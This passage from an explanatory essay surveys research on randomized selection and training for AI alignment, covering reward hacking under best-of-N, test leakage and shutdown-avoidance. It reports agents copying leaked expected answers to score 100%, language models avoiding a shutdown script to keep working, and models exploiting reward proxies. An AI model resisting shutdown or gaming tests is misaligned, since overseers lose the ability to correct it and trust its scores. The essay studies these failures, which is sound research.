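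They tested both methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
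| Armo, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The random selection clearly helped only with the worst reward model, where it prevented a loss but produced almost no gain. The comparison also favors it, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for their method but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With the OASST model, best-of-N's accuracy rose at first and fell only as N increased further, so a smaller N would also have avoided the damage. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N did well with the other reward models because answers were simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

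Many systems put a safety filter before the reward model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that picking the answer with the highest reward score can then favor unsafe answers that the filter missed. In the paper's toy problem, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. Safe answers are worth 0.8 and unsafe answers that pass are worth 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe answers and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, because nearly all the highest scores belonged to unsafe answers that the reward model had overrated.

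Picking at random from the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe share near its starting level, and a chi-squared version of the selection limited its increase. A designer who knew the sizes of the errors could do better with a fixed rule. The share of safe answers is highest at scores near 0.83, so always choosing the candidate closest to that score would pick an unsafe answer only about 0.4% of the time when there are many candidates. The random methods are useful when the designer doesn't know the sizes of the errors.

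Wachi and colleagues found a much smaller effect with real language models. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. The share of selected answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. More candidates made it less likely that only unsafe answers passed the filter, so the whole increase came from unsafe answers outscoring safe ones.

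When they replaced only the reward model, switching from Beaver to the newer Skywork, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% with 256 candidates. Chi-squared sampling with Skywork gave 8.7%. The better ranking thus reversed the trend, and softening the selection lost some of the benefit. The guarantee for chi-squared sampling is also loose. If 2.5% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe and the average squared density ratio is 2, the guaranteed upper limit on the unsafe share of selected answers is 18%, for any N.

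### Whether the gain comes from the draw

Soft selection makes the choice among candidates random and also puts less weight on the highest scores. A fair test has to compare it with methods that only reduce that weight, such as a smaller N.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and similar methods, the average true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection becomes stronger. In the typical case of reward hacking, it rises and then falls. Their procedure, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to find the peak. In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. From around 50 candidates upward, soft best-of-N with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In tests with trained reward models, choosing a good N for ordinary best-of-N also prevented reward hacking.

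A simplified example separates the possible sources of the gain. Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile (from 0 to 1) up to a danger point and is zero above it. The designer estimates from calibration data that the danger point is at the 95th percentile. The table shows the average true value both when this estimate is correct and when the danger point is actually at the 90th percentile.

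| Method | Danger starts at the 95th percentile | Danger starts at the 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One draw from the model | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Soft best-of-50, λ = 5 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Highest of 50 below the 95th percentile | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Soft selection does far better than best-of-50, but best-of-4, which picks among its candidates by a fixed rule, does slightly better still. The gain therefore comes from weaker selection. A fixed rule that avoids the suspicious scores beats everything else by a wide margin if the calibration is right, but nearly always picks a worthless answer if the calibration is wrong, while the weaker methods keep most of their value.

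Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which randomizes the number of candidates, N. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible at the same average proxy reward, so it is useful for a designer who wants the policy that RLHF would produce without doing the training. But it can't raise the true reward above that of the best fixed N. It draws N independently of the answers, so its average true reward is a weighted average of the average true rewards for each N, and the Bayesian proof applies.

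The evidence from robots is similar but noisier. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot repeatedly choose among up to 75 possible movements. A second simulator, which they deliberately made inaccurate, scored each movement for safety and progress. They ran 60 task cases ten times each. With 75 candidates, soft selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the scoring simulator made the arm too sluggish, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it made the arm too responsive. When the predicted object positions were noisy, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Rule violations also fell in all three conditions.

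These gains are modest. With 600 episodes per setting, a difference of four percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. The figures also come from the best of several values of λ for each kind of error, and no single value was best throughout. Reducing N would also have helped in some tasks. When positions were noisy, the robot succeeded in handing over a soda 50% of the time with five candidates and 10% with 75.

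Khattar and colleagues also tried correcting the score by changing its weights on safety and progress. In the hardest tasks involving people, with the overly responsive simulator, the new weights gave 86% safe completion, compared with 68% for soft selection with the original weights. But they made little difference on average across the other tasks with that simulator, and made results worse with the sluggish one. Filtering out every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe was not enough either. With noisy positions, an unsafe movement passed the filter and was chosen in 95 decisions when there were five candidates, and in 161 when there were 75.

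Jain and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-N with their noisy version on 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, using 4,096 candidates. The noisy version was less accurate in seven and more accurate in five. In four of those five, ordinary best-of-N was less accurate than a single draw. On math and chemistry questions, for example, selecting with one reward model reduced accuracy by 12.7% without noise and increased it by 1.9% with noise. They also added noise to Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method, which already weakens the selection. This lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, though usually by less than the margin of error.

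Their noise can also protect privacy, which does require a random draw. Reward models learn from people's judgments, and someone who sends many prompts and studies the selected answers may be able to tell whether a particular judgment was in the training data. With enough noise, removing one person's data changes the probability of any selected answer by at most a fixed factor. If one person can shift a score by at most 0.1, Gumbel noise with a scale of 0.25 limits that factor to about 2.2 per answer. A fixed adjustment to the scores would not hide the difference from someone who knew the adjustment. This use passes the same-frequency test, as a mixed strategy in matching pennies does, because an opponent is trying to learn from the choices.

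When privacy isn't at stake, penalizing uncertain scores is an alternative to randomizing. *From Curiosity to Caution*, whose fixed penalty the previous section described, measures uncertainty by how badly a trained network predicts features of an answer, because such networks tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs. It argues that this method can use the pattern of a reward model's errors, whereas a KL or chi-squared penalty depends only on how likely the answer was. This is an advantage if the answers that are unfamiliar to the predictor are also unfamiliar to the reward model. If the reward model made a confident mistake on an ordinary-looking answer, the penalty would miss it, and only weaker selection or a better reward model would help.

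### Errors with heavy tails

Aminian and colleagues find that softening the selection helps most when the proxy is poor. Besides the typical size of the errors, the frequency of extreme errors matters. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero.

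For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above s is 1/s², for any s of at least 1. The average score is 2, and one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the original model, raises the average score by about 20. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015 nats because it still gives those answers rarely, even though it makes them ten million times as likely. If their high scores are due to error, the average true value stays about the same.

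A cap on the density ratio would rule out that policy, but it wouldn't make the proxy useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing at random among all answers that score above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than they do, the average true value returns to the original model's average as the threshold rises. Almost every answer above a very high threshold is there because of its error. The quantilizer's bound still limits the harm, but selecting for high scores no longer improves the average answer.

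By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values are light-tailed but unbounded, weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, using random strings of text, ordinary model answers and a search for text with very high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed. They warn that future reward models may differ, and that errors are probably not independent of true values in practice.

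Their simplest remedy, limiting the proxy reward to a fixed range, is deterministic. In the example, if scores were capped at 100, an answer given once in 100,000 times could add at most 0.001 to the average. The designer has to choose the cap, and all answers that reach it get the same score.

Later work has replaced the penalty instead. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting *Rényi divergence* keeps the proxy reward bounded for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones. Rényi divergence has a parameter that sets how much large density ratios count. At one end of the parameter's range, the divergence equals the KL divergence, and at the other it depends only on the largest ratio, as the quantilizer's bound does. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*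 (2026) proves guarantees for KL penalties when the reward model is somewhat wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

### Base models that only imitate

All these methods measure closeness to a model that imitates people, which can be very different from closeness to the people themselves. Suppose the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The imitator is still good, since the KL divergence of the people's behavior from it is only 0.01 nats. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

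Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a highly capable system could exploit this gap. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the observed behavior, with more weight on explanations that have shorter programs. One explanation is that people behave as they always have. Another is that they behave this way until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever maximizes the proxy reward. Both fit the data equally well until the event occurs. If the second explanation's program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

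After the event, a policy can therefore switch to maximizing the reward while adding only about Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it then continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened can still occur. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and Δ might exceed any limit a developer would set. But it shows that a small KL divergence from an imitator is not evidence of humanlike behavior in new situations.

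Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained it, as a teacher talking to a student, to make the student's replies sound positive, with a strict limit on the total KL divergence from the original model over each conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used most of the allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which the original model itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

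A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. The trained model still sampled its words at random, but this did not prevent the problem. A quantilizer with a small q could fail in the same way because its bound is also relative to the imitator.

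They propose using a more cautious imitator as the base. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations put the chance of pressing the button at 0, 1% and 5%, the imitator uses 0. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the set includes the true explanation, any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the people's actual behavior.

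Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small collection of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. The imitator would also need people available to answer its queries, though less often over time. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take an action to which the imitator gives zero probability, so this protection doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

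## Random choices in training

Developers can also randomly choose parts of the training process, including the environments in which a system practices, the rewards it receives, the outputs that people label, the random seed, the tests to hold back and the noise that protects people's data. All of these random choices create variety, but developers can often plan that variety instead. Some also keep a choice hidden, which matters when something adapts to what it can predict, as models do to whatever earns reward and developers do to whatever they measure.

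### Environments

A robot trained in one simulated kitchen may fail in a real one with different lighting. In *domain randomization*, developers draw the features of each training environment at random from a range meant to include real conditions. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the most success in simulation and on real robots when backgrounds, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position all vary at once.

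The same method works for language models that use software tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 4,000 tasks containing typos, duplicate tools or misleading tool descriptions, and compared it with one trained on clean tasks. Misleading descriptions lowered accuracy by 45.0 percentage points for the clean-trained model and 33.1 for the model with varied training. Varied training also helped with runtime errors, such as a tool timing out, which neither model had met in training. These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for the clean-trained model and 23.1 for the other, partly because the model with varied training gave up less often after an error. Accuracy on clean tasks was about the same, at 63.8% for the clean-trained model and 64.3% for the other.

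Zhou and colleagues drew the problems evenly from 16 kinds. Cycling through the 16 kinds would have given the same mixture, so domain randomization fails the same-frequency test unless the system can detect and exploit its position in the schedule.

Planned choices can work better than random ones. Independent random draws leave gaps and clusters by chance, whereas a *Sobol sequence* spaces its points evenly. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) used such a sequence to place objects for a robot's first demonstrations. Success was at least as high as with independent draws on all five tasks, with gains of 3.5 and 8.2 points on the two simulated ones. *Policy Learning and Evaluation with Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2022) had found that evenly spread draws also reduce noise in reinforcement learning, though they can do worse on some contrived problems.

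Ankile and colleagues then started later episodes from positions where the robot had failed, and used the remaining episodes for the least explored positions. For one policy, 95% of the failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so choosing positions uniformly at random would have used most of the operator's time on positions the robot could already handle. Combined with a learned way of choosing among movements, this plan raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 points over a method with uniform starts.

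Randomizing the training environments works least well when few of them distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages at least 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may never correct it. If the cheese were elsewhere in real use, this mouse would competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*.

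*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses mazes by regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is off its route, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep showing it such mazes. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best possible under any later mixture of the same mazes.

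In the experiments, domain randomization needed about 10% of the mazes to be telling ones in two tasks, and 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method did well in all three tasks with as few as one telling maze in 100,000, but it had to be given the best possible score for each maze. When it estimated that score from past attempts, it did worse than domain randomization on the hardest task. The adversary also needs a correct reward in the rare telling mazes and a way to find them.

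The result depends on which mazes the mouse sees and how often, not on surprise, because the mouse sees each maze before it moves. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) similarly concludes that, in a standard class of control problems, the advantage of randomizing depends on a well-designed sampling distribution.

### Reward functions

A reward function that never changes is easy for a model to exploit. For open-ended tasks, developers often have a language model judge each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well organized". If the rubric stays fixed, the model being trained can learn a template that satisfies such a criterion on every prompt without improving its answers.

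*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stronger judge not used in training graded the models on separate medical and research questions. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the full rubric, its medical score peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% late in training, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the late average to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions.

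Almost every setting had only one training run, so the small medical gain could be noise. The methods also reached similar peaks, so a developer who can run the stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training near the peak.

The criteria may not need to be chosen at random. The model sees the prompt but not which criteria are in force, so it can't tailor its answer to them, and a fixed rotation would hide them equally well. Yang and colleagues already choose their subsets of criteria with a deterministic formula, based on the prompt's label and the step number. Dropping criteria also leaves the relative rewards unchanged when averaged over the subsets, before the algorithm rescales them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from noisier updates for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion, but they offer this as an intuition.

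If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Removing near-duplicates together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Developers can also use several reward models. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 from each of two models, while a trick scores 14 from one and 0 from the other. Choosing a reward model at random gives the trick an average of 7, the same as averaging the two scores, so training favors the trick. Using the lower score gives the trick 0 and the honest answer 6, so training favors the honest answer. This fixed rule protects better than random choice as long as the models don't share the flaw, but it requires running both models on each answer instead of one.

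### Choosing which outputs people label

A developer can try to repair a flawed reward before training instead of varying it. Expert labels are expensive, so the developer must choose which outputs the experts label. Labeling typical outputs has the same weakness as drawing typical mazes, because a judge may be accurate on nearly everything the model now writes but badly wrong about a rare kind of output, which training will then make common.

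Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling* for this problem. Let γ be the base model, h the true reward and r the judge's reward after the repair. Training on a reward f with strength λ is assumed to produce the policy

π_f(y) ∝ γ(y) exp(λf(y)),

as under the KL penalty in the previous section. If ρ is the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label, the value lost by training on r instead of h is at most

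(λ/2) · C(ρ) · Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures how much error remains in the repaired judge on outputs like the labeled ones. The *coverage factor* C(ρ) is the largest value of π_f(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all rewards f that the developer considers possible. It is large if some possible trained model would often produce an output that the experts would rarely see.

The envelope takes each output's highest probability under any of the possible trained models, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1:

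m(y) = max over f of π_f(y), Z = Σ_y m(y), ρ*(y) = m(y)/Z.

The envelope distribution has the smallest possible coverage factor, Z. For any distribution ρ, m(y) ≤ C(ρ)ρ(y) for every output y by definition, and summing over the outputs gives Z ≤ C(ρ). This is a minimax result because the developer chooses ρ before the worst reward in the set takes effect, but it minimizes only one part of an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself.

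Suppose a model writes an ordinary medical note 98% of the time and makes each of two kinds of invention 1% of the time. Training might leave these probabilities unchanged, or might raise either invention to 91%. The highest probabilities the three kinds of output can reach are therefore 0.98, 0.91 and 0.91, which add up to 2.8. The envelope assigns labels in proportion to these, with 35% going to ordinary notes and 32.5% to each invention. Its coverage factor is 2.8, compared with 91 for labeling the model's normal output.

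A developer can't list every possible reward for a language model, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true and repaired rewards both lie within a certain distance of the original, flawed judge. The envelope then depends only on the model trained on that judge. The developer draws outputs from this model and accepts rarer ones with higher probability. Developers usually can't check the distance assumption, and the method requires an extra training run against the flawed judge.

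In the main experiment, a model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled notes. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
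| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling the base model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. An AI system, rather than physicians, rated the quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would agree with the ratings.

A simpler experiment used trivia questions for which the user believed a wrong answer. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but training on a judge that rewarded agreement would have raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% with base-model draws but 2.1% with envelope draws. There were only 116 possible answers, and labeling them all took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 base-model draws.

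Someone with the list of 116 answers could have labeled each one once. The true reward doesn't change in response to the draw, so the experts' sample doesn't have to be secret. Random sampling is useful here because nobody can list all the notes a language model might write.

### Seeds and finished runs

A *seed* is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, including a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Changing the seed can change behavior that developers care about. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that safety failures correlated at only 0.81 between models with the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds. The correlation was 0.98 when only the seed of the later training differed.

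Average scores can hide differences between models trained with different random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates how two fine-tuned copies can both be 60% accurate and still disagree on many individual questions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some cognitive biases were almost absent after fine-tuning with certain seeds and much stronger after the same fine-tuning with others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report, so a comparison of two training methods based on one run of each may mostly reflect chance.

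Using seeds 1 to 10 gives as much variety as drawing ten seeds at random. The harder decision is which finished run to keep.

Suppose 20% of runs are bad in some way that matters for safety, and a safety test passes 10% of bad runs and 90% of good ones. Of 1,000 runs, 20 bad and 720 good ones pass. A run chosen at random from those that pass is bad with probability 20/740, or 2.7%.

Suppose ten runs have passed and the developer keeps the one with the highest performance score. If bad runs that pass also score highest, perhaps because they exploit the scoring, the chosen run is bad whenever any of the ten is bad. The chance of that is 1 − (720/740)¹⁰, or 24%.

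| Which of ten passing runs to keep | Score unrelated to badness | Bad runs score highest | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 2.7% | 24% | 24% |
| Fifth-highest score | 2.7% | Under 0.001% | 24% |
| First to finish | 2.7% | 2.7% | 24% |
| Random choice | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

A fixed rule for choosing a run does worst when any bad run is always in the position the rule picks. As with the quantilizer, only a random choice has the same risk however the bad runs are arranged. But keeping the first run to finish is just as safe unless somebody can influence the order in which runs finish, so most of the protection comes from ignoring the score.

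A Bayesian would still pick the top scorer if scores were unrelated to badness, since the risk is the same and the performance is better. Even if bad runs score highest, the top scorer beats a random choice when its extra performance is worth more than 21% of the harm a bad run would do. For greater harms, a Bayesian who trusts this pattern would use another fixed rule, such as picking the second-highest scorer, which is bad only 2.8% of the time because at least two of the ten runs would have to be bad.

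These figures assume that runs go wrong independently. A commenter on *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that ideas for training safe systems may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the training recipe is bad, so that every seed gives a bad run. A developer who retrains until something passes will end up with a bad run 20% of the time. A single failed test raises the chance that the recipe is bad from 20% to 69%, so a developer should count failures, and trying a new seed is a poor response to repeated ones.

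### Tests held back from training

The post mainly argues that a test is much more useful for choosing among finished runs than as part of training. In its example, 90% of runs are misaligned (they pursue the wrong aims), and a test passes 90% of aligned runs and 10% of misaligned ones. Half of the runs that pass are therefore aligned. If developers instead train the model to pass, and a small change is enough to hide a fault from the test, the post estimates that only about 10% of the resulting models will be aligned. The one-half figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the estimate for models trained to pass depends on how training fixes the failures.

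The post concedes that a weak test helps little when good runs are rare. If 1% of runs are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of the passing runs are aligned. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that developers should hold some in reserve and train on others.

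Drawing the reserved test scenarios at random protects against training to the test. Suppose a model still behaves badly in 10 of 100 scenarios. If the developers draw 20 scenarios after training, the draw will include at least one of those ten about 90% of the time. If they announce the 20 in advance and train until the model passes them, all ten failures could be among the other 80. A published rotation tests each scenario as often as random draws would, but it loses this protection because the model or its developers can adapt to it.

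That secrecy is easy to lose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files left over from earlier tests. They copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. With the files gone and no tools available, the same skill scored 68.1%. On six sets of tests, agents with access to the answers always scored 100%, while scores without the files or tools ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Choosing the original cases at random would not have helped. Developers have to discard leaked tests and draw new ones from a pool that hasn't leaked.

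Reusing a test makes it less reliable even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose 100 runs would each pass 80% of all possible questions, and developers compare them on the same 100. The best run will score about 89% by luck, but only about 80% on fresh questions. Repeating a safety test until it gives the desired result is also misleading. If a bad run has an independent 10% chance of passing each fresh set of questions, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. Developers can limit these problems by fixing the number of attempts in advance, recording every result and saving one set of questions for a single final decision.

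Repeated selection can also build up faults over generations of models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a true value. Models that scored well on a fixed test were copied more often into the next generation. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group, which scored well but did harm, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, partly because the other groups contained some too. Changing the questions reduced deception significantly only when evaluators also got better at recognizing true value. The simulation is a toy model, but the problem is general, because replacing poor questions with others from the same pool doesn't fix the test.

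### Noise for privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It is the clearest case in training where a random draw is indispensable. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible results. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. Developers allow a very small δ because it makes the requirement easier to meet.

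No useful deterministic procedure can satisfy this definition with δ below 1. Suppose a procedure produces model A from one dataset and a different model, B, when one person's records are changed. Let S contain only A. The output is in S with probability 1 for the first dataset and 0 for the second, so the condition would require 1 ≤ δ. To satisfy the definition, a deterministic procedure must therefore return the same model after any one-person change. Since a series of such changes can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, the procedure must return the same model for all of them, so it learns nothing from the records.

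To train a network privately, developers usually calculate how each example would change the weights and shrink any change that exceeds a set limit. They then sum the changes and add random noise in proportion to the limit. The limit keeps each person's influence small, and the noise hides the influence that remains. More noise gives more privacy but makes learning less accurate.

A fixed schedule of noise would destroy the guarantee, even if each value appeared as often as it would in random noise. A known adjustment to the scores would do the same in Jain and colleagues' method for selecting answers. Even someone who didn't know the noise could compare two runs that used the same noise, one with a person's records and one without, and any difference would come from those records. The noise must therefore be drawn anew for each run as well as kept secret.

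The guarantee also limits how much one malicious record can do. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, it could raise the chance of a harmful result from 1% to at most 1.65%. But this factor of 1.65 multiplies with each added record, so ten malicious records could raise the chance by a factor of up to 148, which is no useful limit when the chance starts at 1%. Privacy noise also doesn't correct a fault that comes from the data as a whole.

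## Training agents to choose at random whether to stay on

A Bayesian agent can randomize without loss only between options it values equally. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a safety measure based on roughly the reverse inference. Developers would train an agent to choose at random between shutting down early and shutting down late. They would take the random choice as a sign that the agent prefers neither, and would expect it not to spend money, time or effort on influencing when it shuts down.

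The proposal responds to the worry that an agent can usually achieve more of its goals by staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions explain at least part of the resistance.

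In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) presents training agents to choose at random whether to stay on as a third line of defense. The first two are training an agent to do what people want and training it to dislike resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human judgments. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. Choosing at random is a simpler trait, so it might be easier to train, and it would still protect people if the agent's goals turned out to be wrong.

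### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

A *trajectory* is one possible life of an agent, meaning the whole sequence of situations and actions up to its shutdown. Thornley defines preference purely by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The trait that Thornley wants is *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. It has two parts:

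1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose an agent's task is to earn money. If it satisfies POST, it always chooses a long trajectory that earns $5 over a long one that earns $4. But when the choice is between one of these and a short trajectory that earns $1, it chooses at random.

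This differs from ordinary indifference, which any small improvement to one option can turn into a preference. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single scale of utility fits these choices, because pistachio would have to equal two flavors of unequal value. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. This person might still prefer pistachio to mint with raisins, whereas no change in earnings, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

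This approach requires the agent's preferences to be incomplete. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that, under some plausible conditions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. If it valued a short and a long trajectory equally, adding one dollar to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and adding one dollar to the short one would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

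### A reward that favors variety

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train this trait, which they named Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times. On run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, minus the number of times it would have done so if it had chosen all lengths equally often. The reward therefore shrinks for a length the agent has overused and grows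 for one it has underused.

Suppose a run ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run. With λ = 0.9, a first long run with the best coin earns 1. A second long run would then earn 0.95, and a short one 1.05. After two long runs, a third would earn 0.90, and a short one 1.11. The table shows the average totals for an agent that always collects the best coin.

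| How the agent chooses the length | Total over 4 runs | Total over 32 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always long | 3.70 | 15.9 |
| Long with probability 0.75 | 3.93 | 29.3 |
| Fair coin before each run | 4.01 | 32.7 |
| Alternately long and short | 4.11 | 32.9 |

Alternating earns the most, so an agent that could remember its last choice would learn a fixed schedule. Developers prevent this by making every run look the same and hiding any record of earlier runs from the agent. The only fixed rules left are "always long" and "always short", and flipping a fair coin earns more than either, for the same reason that it helps a driver who can't count stop signs. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under these conditions chooses each length with the same probability and collects as much as possible given the length of the run.

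They measure the two halves of this behavior separately. A policy's *neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length,

−Σₗ P(l) log₂ P(l),

which for two lengths is 1 if the split is even, 0.5 if it is 89 to 11, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Its *usefulness* is

Σₗ P(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l],

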